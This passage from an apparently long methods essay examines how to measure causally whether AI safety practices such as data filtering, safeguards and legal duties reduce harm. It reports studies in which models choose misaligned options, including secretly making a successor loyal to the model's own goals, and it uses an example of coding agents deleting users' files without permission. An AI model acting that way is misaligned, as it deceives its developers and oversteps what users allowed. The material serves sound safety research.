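Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, conclude that E-values can be both. Using data on 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, they compared rates of later psychiatric diagnoses between those who had used anti-inflammatory painkillers and those who hadn't. Adjusting for all 14 available confounders gave a risk ratio of 1.15, which they treated as the truth. The unadjusted ratio was 1.24, a bias of just 7%, and its E-value was 1.79. Yet the 14 confounders together had ratios of 9.93 with painkiller use and 261 with psychiatric diagnosis, because these ratios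 compare the most extreme combinations of all 14. Hidden causes can therefore have ratios far above the E-value and still cause little bias. A high E-value also isn't reassuring when there may be many hidden causes, because their combined ratios can exceed it. Latent hazard is likely to combine many causes, since it could depend on a model's capabilities, its training data and how it learned to pursue goals.

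Researchers also tend to use E-values to defend their results. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) found that few papers with E-values concluded that confounding threatened their findings, and that the E-values in those few papers overlapped with those in more confident papers. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) accept that selective reporting is probably widespread. They point out that only 34 of the 87 papers in Blum, Tan and Ioannidis's review named a specific confounder that might be missing, and that 33 gave an E-value for the estimate but not for the confidence interval. They want researchers to name specific confounders, report E-values for both the estimate and the confidence interval, and compare the E-value with the effects of variables they measured.

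Among the released models, about six in one group and two in the other were harmful, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio of roughly 0.3 to 6. Because this interval includes 1, chance alone could explain the result, without any hidden cause.

### Negative controls

A researcher can also test for bias directly, by finding an outcome that the practice cannot affect and checking whether the practice appears to affect it anyway. Epidemiologists call such an outcome a negative control outcome.

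Suppose the practice is an output filter that blocks information about biological weapons, and the harm is weapons-related misuse. The control could be how often a model deletes users' files without permission while working as a coding agent. If, in the invented example, 4% of low-hazard models and 20% of high-hazard ones do this whether or not they have the filter, then 10.4% of released models with the filter will do it, compared with 6.3% of those without it. A weapons filter doesn't make a model delete files, so the difference must come from something else.

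In this example, the control also measures the size of the bias. The filter's apparent effect on file deletion is a ratio of 1.65, and dividing the misuse ratio of 1.32 by it gives the correct 0.80. But this works only because high hazard multiplies both misuse and file deletion by five. If high hazard only doubled file deletion, the control's ratio would be 1.23 and the corrected misuse ratio would be 1.08. The control would still show that the estimate was biased, but dividing by its ratio would make a useful filter look slightly harmful.

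A good negative control depends on the same hidden causes as the harm. If file deletion were unrelated to hazard, it would show no difference between the groups, even though the misuse comparison could still be badly biased. The filter must also not affect the control, but it might if it sometimes interrupts an agent halfway through a task. A negative control also cannot show whether the bias comes from release decisions or from developers adding filters to their most dangerous models.

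Anthropic's comparison of Claude Haiku 4.5 with two better-protected models is an accidental negative control, because the better-protected models misbehaved more in ways the extra protections should hardly affect. The evidence is weak because it covers only three models, but it suggests that a comparison of their weapons-related harm would also have been biased.

### The records these methods need

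| Method | Records on released models | Records on unreleased models |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | Practice, hazard or test score, harm | Number, practice, hazard or test score |
| Heckman's model | Practice, harm, a cause of release unrelated to harm | Number, practice, the same cause of release |
| Worst-case bounds | Practice, harm | Number with and without the practice |
| Smith and VanderWeele's bound for released models | Practice, harm, estimates of the two ratios | None |
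| Negative controls | Practice, harm, an outcome the practice cannot affect | None |

Dunn and Beltran propose an audit for drug discovery that would supply most of this information if AI developers adopted it. The audit records how many candidates reached each stage, links each decision to the safety rule or finding behind it, and separates safety from other reasons for stopping, such as cost. It also distinguishes results that nobody produced from results that exist but are inaccessible. For AI models, the inaccessible results include test results for shelved models such as GPT-6.1 Astra. If developers published them, a study of test scores would need no weights or bounds for those models.

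An audit would also need a rule for what counts as a model. Counting every variant a developer tests would give a far lower release rate than counting only finished candidates, and calculations such as Yang and Chen's sensitivity curve also need the number of variants.

The main disclosure rules of 2025 and 2026 mostly concern models that reach the market. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, including a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. These developers must also send a state office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Those summaries may cover some unreleased models, but the act exempts them from public-records requests. Under the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from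 July 2025, developers of the most capable models give the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model they market, and publish a summary only where that is needed to assess or reduce the risk. Researchers could use the published documents to record developers' practices and some hazard assessments. But neither set of rules makes developers publish how many models they decided not to release, so outsiders can't calculate even the worst-case bounds.

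## Experiments, within-family comparisons and natural experiments

Weights and bounds need records that outsiders rarely have, and they only repair a comparison that developers' choices have already distorted. It is safer to start from a comparison in which how dangerous a model was did not affect whether it got the safety practice. Researchers can create such a comparison most directly by training the models themselves.

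### Training models with and without the practice

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering the pre-training data can keep a model from learning facts that might help someone make a biological weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A blocklist picked out documents with at least two suspicious terms. The strict filter removed all of these, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pre-training. The milder filter passed them to a classifier, which put many back. They tried both filters in the main stage and in a shorter final stage with better data. They kept the architecture and training settings identical. In a shorter account, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, gives this as the reason the study can support causal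 claims.

The WMDP-Bio test asks about related biology that is harmless in itself. In one version the model chooses among four answers, and in the other it judges each answer without seeing the rest. Guessing would score about 25% on both.

| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the final stage | Choosing among four | Judging separately | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
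| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Milder | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Milder | Milder | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Milder | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All four filtered models score lower on this biology than the unfiltered one, by 6 to 9 points on the first version and 10 to 12 on the second. The researchers chose the filters before training, so how dangerous a model was cannot have influenced which filter it got, if any. They also report failures, for example that adding documents with false biology did not help.

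The main statistical weakness is that four of the five models are compared with the same unfiltered model. If that model learned an unusual amount of biology by chance, all four differences would be too large. Scores can also vary considerably between runs. On LAMBADA, one of the general benchmarks, the filtered models ranged from 47% to 54%, so a half-point change in the general average means little.

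Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, used the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as a starting point to test whether models behave badly because their training data is full of stories about AI behaving badly. They trained a second model on data with most text about AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which described AI systems choosing harmful actions in one model's data and good actions in the other's.

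The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with two options. In one, the model designs its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the "article" questions but not those in the "textbook" questions.

| Pre-training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
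|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a very large effect, which extended to scenarios that the documents didn't cover. The effect of the bad examples was small and didn't extend to those scenarios. Tice and colleagues had enough computing power for only one training run of each kind, at about 20,000 hours on a high-end chip. Their error bars come from rewording the prompts eight ways, so they don't include random variation between training runs. That variation could easily explain a 6-point difference but is unlikely to explain a 36-point one.

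It is less clear why removing text about AI helped. The filter removed about 9% of the pre-training data, and the researchers filled the gap by repeating other documents. Training another model with a random 9% removed instead would show how much of the 14-point improvement came from removing text about AI in particular.

After all four models had gone through the same post-training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time and the model with good examples chose it 9% of the time. The model with bad examples also chose it less often than the ordinary model, the opposite of what anyone would have predicted from testing only the base models.

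### Why small experiments may not carry over

These models are small. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that one of their training runs took about 3 × 10²² arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 300 times as many. König and colleagues point out that no number of small runs can establish that a result holds at a larger scale, so someone has to check it with larger runs.

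Research on choosing training data gives some idea how well small runs predict large ones. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that small and large models agreed only moderately on how to rank data recipes, with a rank correlation below 0.75, but the correlation rose above 0.92 when researchers trained the small models with a much lower learning rate. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) is also fairly encouraging, since small models tended to predict the target model poorly only when they were about 370 times smaller. But agreement about which recipe is better doesn't establish the size of an effect, and a tendency to deceive may not scale as smoothly as the ability to predict text.

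*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested a method related to Tice and colleagues' on models of up to 110 billion parameters. The researchers continued pre-training on documents about a fictional shipping dispatcher who follows a charter of rules, and gave control models the same amount of unrelated text. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90% of the time.

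That effect was fragile. When the researchers changed 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, to favour profit, the rate fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so researchers who only asked about its values would have missed the change. The effect also depended on the type of fine-tuning. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the model learned from worked examples, but by only 8 when it learned from rewards without writing out its reasoning first.

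A real developer's post-training contains far more than 8,192 examples, and some of them will probably conflict with what the developer taught earlier. Model size also mattered. The documents had no effect on the smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters, although the researchers tried smaller amounts on it. A team that could afford only that model might have concluded that the method never works.

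An effect can also depend on how people use the model. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so filtering may achieve much less in a chatbot that can search the web. Filtering held up better against tampering, as the filtered models still scored below the original unfiltered model after training on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

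O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity. Other groups had filtered out toxic text and found that their models sometimes became easier to attack. The distinction may be too simple, since Tice and colleagues' filter did reduce a tendency.

Fine-tuning an existing model costs far less than training a new one, but a fine-tuning experiment may measure a different effect. König and colleagues give privacy as an example. Fine-tuning experiments usually train a model on the same text several times, so it memorises more than it would from seeing the text once in pre-training, and the experiments overestimate how much private information leaks.

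### Randomising a safeguard among users

Developers can avoid the problem of scale by experimenting on the finished product. In a staged rollout, a developer turns on a new safeguard for a few users and extends it in steps, to catch faults before they affect everyone. If the developer chooses at random who gets the safeguard first, the rollout is also a randomised experiment.

Suppose a safeguard halves misuse, which was 10 cases per 100,000 conversations before the rollout. In the second week, a new jailbreak spreads and doubles misuse.

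| Week | Users with the safeguard | Misuse with it, per 100,000 | Misuse without it, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 50% | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 100% | 10 | no users left |

Misuse is at 10 before and after the rollout, so a before-and-after comparison makes the safeguard look useless. In each of the first two weeks, comparing users with and without the safeguard gives the correct answer. By the third week, every user has the safeguard, leaving no comparison group. This is a reason to keep a small group without it for longer.

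The release decision doesn't bias this comparison. It comes before the developer assigns the safeguard, so it can't make the two groups of users differ. It only limits the result to this model.

Experiments on rare harms need large groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 10 to 5 cases per 100,000 with the usual two-sided test, the developer needs about 470,000 conversations in each group. It should randomise by user, because someone whose request the safeguard blocks could otherwise try again in a new conversation without it. Randomising by user raises the number of conversations needed, because one user's conversations resemble each other. Users can also share jailbreaks across the two groups, which breaks the assumption of no interference.

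The developer must also look equally hard for misuse in both groups to avoid detection bias. Some safeguards are too important to withhold, and for those the developer can only compare a stronger version with a weaker one.

When users choose the model themselves, their reasons may also affect how they judge its answers. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show how to avoid this problem with a small experiment and a simulator. The experiment randomly assigns a model to each user, and the simulator reruns every model on stored prompts.

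Let X be the prompt, M the answer and Y the user's rating of it. The experiment provides r(x, m), the average rating that randomly assigned users give answer m to prompt x. The simulator provides the probability that model a gives that answer. Together they give the average rating model a would get if everybody used it:

$$E[Y(a)\mid X=x]=\sum_m P_{\text{sim}}(M=m\mid x,a)\;r(x,m).$$

In an invented example, half of all users are patient. Patient users accept 90% of full answers and 70% of partial refusals, while impatient users accept 70% and 30%. Randomly assigned users therefore accept 80% of full answers and 50% of partial refusals. In the simulator, a cautious model answers fully 60% of the time and a bolder one 90%. But in the logs, 80% of the cautious model's users are patient, compared with 20% of the bolder model's.

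| | Cautious model | Bolder model |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted answers in the logs | 76% | 70% |
| Accepted answers if everybody used the model | 68% | 77% |

More log entries would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the experiment and the simulator are enough to recover the true values, and that the logs can then help only by making the estimate more precise. Whether the logs do so depends on the case, and none of the six ways of using the data that Jin and Syrgkanis compared was always best. Comparing the randomized groups directly would also be unbiased, but the simulator lets a rating of one model's answer count towards any model that would give the same answer.

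The proof assumes that a user's hidden traits affect the answer only through the stored prompt. That is reasonable for a single question, but Jin and Syrgkanis say it generally fails in longer exchanges. Someone trying to jailbreak a model will rephrase a request after each refusal, and rerunning the stored conversation with another model cannot show what that person would have typed next. The method is therefore better suited to rating ordinary answers than to studying determined misuse.

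### What a shared developer or base model removes

Outsiders can't randomise another company's safeguards, but they can compare models from the same family. Let Y_ij be the attack success rate of model j in family i, and let α_i stand for everything the family's members share. Subtracting each family's average removes α_i:

$$Y_{ij}=\alpha_i+\beta A_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}\quad\Rightarrow\quad Y_{ij}-\bar Y_i=\beta\,(A_{ij}-\bar A_i)+(\varepsilon_{ij}-\bar\varepsilon_i).$$

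Comparing models from the same developer removes stable differences in budget and general care. If the models share a base model, the comparison also removes differences in pre-training data and architecture. A family in which every model has the practice, or none does, contributes nothing to the estimate of β.

Anything that differs between models in the same family remains in ε, including the developer's reasons for treating them differently. Suppose a company's small model has an attack success rate of 10%, and its flagship would have a rate of 18%. The company gives only the flagship a safeguard, which lowers its rate to 13%. In a within-family comparison, the safeguard then appears to add 3 points, when it really removes 5. Anthropic tends to give its more capable models stronger protection, which would create this pattern. A developer may also have shelved other members of the family,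 so release can still be a collider.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) reports a within-family result that changed after one more adjustment. The outcome is conformity rather than safety. Conformity here means how often a model gives the same answer as other models when many answers would do. Parikh asked 105 models to name a tree, a tool and so on, and 95% of the answers for trees were "oak". Each model's score is the average of −log₂ p over its answers, where p is roughly the share of other models' answers that match, so a lower score means more conformity.

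Newer models seemed to conform more, but the trend weakened when Parikh compared flagships only with flagships and small models only with small models. Among 58 models from six major developers, the within-lineage correlation between release order and score was −0.27 (p = 0.042). A lineage can run from a flagship such as Gemini 2.5 Pro to a small, fast model such as Gemini 3.6 Flash. When flagships and small models were separated, the correlation shrank to −0.12 (p = 0.42).

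The two correlations are close enough that chance could account for much of the gap, so this doesn't prove that model size explains the first result. The average also hides differences among the six lineages, four of which still became more conformist while Claude's flagships became less so. Without Claude, the adjusted correlation is −0.40 (p = 0.014), but Parikh decided to exclude Claude after seeing the data and treats that figure as exploratory. A safety researcher comparing six developers would face the same choices, and could find a trend or none depending on which they made.

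Comparing models built from the same base model rules out pre-training as the cause of their differences. DeepSeek built v3-0324 and v3.2 from the same base model, yet they scored 1.61 and 3.23, so Parikh attributes the difference to later training. But v3.2 had both additional training and a new reinforcement-learning recipe, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Li and colleagues' distilled models left a similar ambiguity. The DeepSeek scores were also closer, at 1.48 and 2.03, when Parikh asked for each model's most likely answer instead of a random sample, so much of the gap came from how widely v3.2 spreads its answers.

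Some developers publish a copy of the model after each stage of training. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the score fell from 5.88 to 2.44 with fine-tuning on example answers, and only to 2.15 after the two later stages. Part of the first drop comes from the model learning to answer questions at all. Successive copies differ only by the stage between them, so a researcher could compare copies from before and after safety training in the same way. The result would apply to that stage at that point in the training sequence, and to developers that publish their intermediate models.

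The cleanest comparison in the census is within each model, an approach Li and colleagues also used. Of the 25 models whose reasoning users could switch off, 22 conformed more at their usual setting than with reasoning off.

### Natural experiments

In a natural experiment, an outside event or rule assigns the treatment for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Economists rely heavily on three methods for analysing such cases, but there seems to be no established example of anyone using them to measure whether an AI safety practice works. The closest example is in preference learning, where developers train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Frauen and colleagues cite work by Xia and others that uses instrumental variables, one of the three methods, to remove confounding from this process. That work could improve a safety practice, but it doesn't measure how well any practice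 works.

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated group over the same period:

$$(\bar Y_{\text{treated, after}}-\bar Y_{\text{treated, before}})-(\bar Y_{\text{untreated, after}}-\bar Y_{\text{untreated, before}}).$$

Suppose one developer adds a filter in March and its attack success rate falls from 20% to 14%, while another developer adds nothing and its rate falls from 16% to 13%. The estimated effect is −6 − (−3), or −3 points. This estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the filter, the first developer's rate would also have fallen by 3 points. If it would instead have fallen by the same *proportion* as the other's, to 16.25%, the effect is −2.25 points.

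Reverse causation can break the assumption. The first developer may have added the filter because a new jailbreak had just raised the developer's rate from 17% to 20%. If the developer also fixed that jailbreak separately, the rate might have fallen to 14% without the filter, in which case the filter had no effect. Several earlier months of data would show the jump, but not what would have happened next without the filter.

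An instrumental variable changes who gets the treatment, shares no causes with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through the treatment. The obesity research used genetic variants as instruments for BMI, and Whitfill wanted a similar instrument for algorithmic progress.

For a safety practice, a lottery would be ideal. Suppose a public institute offers free filtering software to 100 of 200 developers at random. Sixty of the winners use such a filter, as do 20 of the losers, and the average attack success rates are 22% and 24%. The estimated effect is the difference in outcomes divided by the difference in use:

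$$\frac{E[Y\mid Z{=}1]-E[Y\mid Z{=}0]}{E[A\mid Z{=}1]-E[A\mid Z{=}0]}=\frac{22-24}{0.6-0.2}=-5\text{ points},$$

where Z = 1 means winning. This is the average effect for developers who use the filter only because they won, provided that winning puts nobody off. If the institute's staff also give the winners general safety advice, the calculation wrongly credits the filter with the benefits of that advice.

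### A legal compute threshold as a cutoff

Regression discontinuity uses a rule that assigns treatment at a cutoff. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of a hospital that treats newborns who weigh less than 1,500 grams. Babies just below and just above that weight should be nearly identical apart from the treatment. If the treatment instead starts above a cutoff c of some variable X, the effect at the cutoff is

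$$\lim_{x\downarrow c}E[Y\mid X{=}x]-\lim_{x\uparrow c}E[Y\mid X{=}x].$$

The key assumption is that nothing else changes abruptly at the cutoff c. This fails if people can choose which side of the cutoff they fall on. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* mentions that irregularities in Chilean data on school class sizes rule out using the method there.

Laws on AI have such cutoffs. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law defines a frontier model by a cutoff of 10²⁶. But a developer plans its computing budget before training begins and can choose to stay below a cutoff.

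Suppose 20 models would naturally end up just below a size cutoff above which legal duties apply, and 20 just above it. In each group, half come from careful developers and have an attack success rate of 10%, and half come from careless developers and have a rate of 30%. The duties have no effect on safety, but the careless developers shrink their ten larger models to below the cutoff to avoid the paperwork. The models above the cutoff now average 10% and those below it 23%, so the duties appear to cut the attack success rate by more than half.

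Researchers can look for signs that developers are keeping models just below a legal threshold. *Discretion at the Margin* (2026) found that Colombian public bodies' contracts cluster at the legal threshold that applies to each body. These clusters move when the thresholds change each year with the minimum wage, while clusters at round numbers stay where they are. If many AI models were trained with just under 10²⁵ operations, and the cluster moved after a change in the law, developers would almost certainly be avoiding the rule. *Causal Inference under Threshold Manipulation* (2025) estimates effects despite clustering by modelling the whole distribution of cases around the threshold. However, the method was designed for marketing data on customers, who far outnumber large AI models.

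Even if every developer were honest, there would be too few models near the EU's cutoff. If 30 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, only about three would be within 20% of it. The duties also all take effect at the same cutoff, so a jump there would measure the effect of the law and not of any one practice. There might be no jump at all if a company applied the same precautions to its smaller models. More generally, *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) points out that a threshold can change people's incentives whether or not they receive the treatment, and a comparison at the cutoff doesn't isolate that effect.

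A cutoff inside a company's own service would work much better. Suppose a filter gives each request a danger score and blocks it above 0.50. Thousands of requests will score between 0.49 and 0.51, and users who don't know their scores can't aim for one side. The developer could compare what users do after a barely blocked request with what they do after a barely allowed one, for instance whether they then ask for something more dangerous. The result would apply only to borderline requests, and only the developer has the scores.
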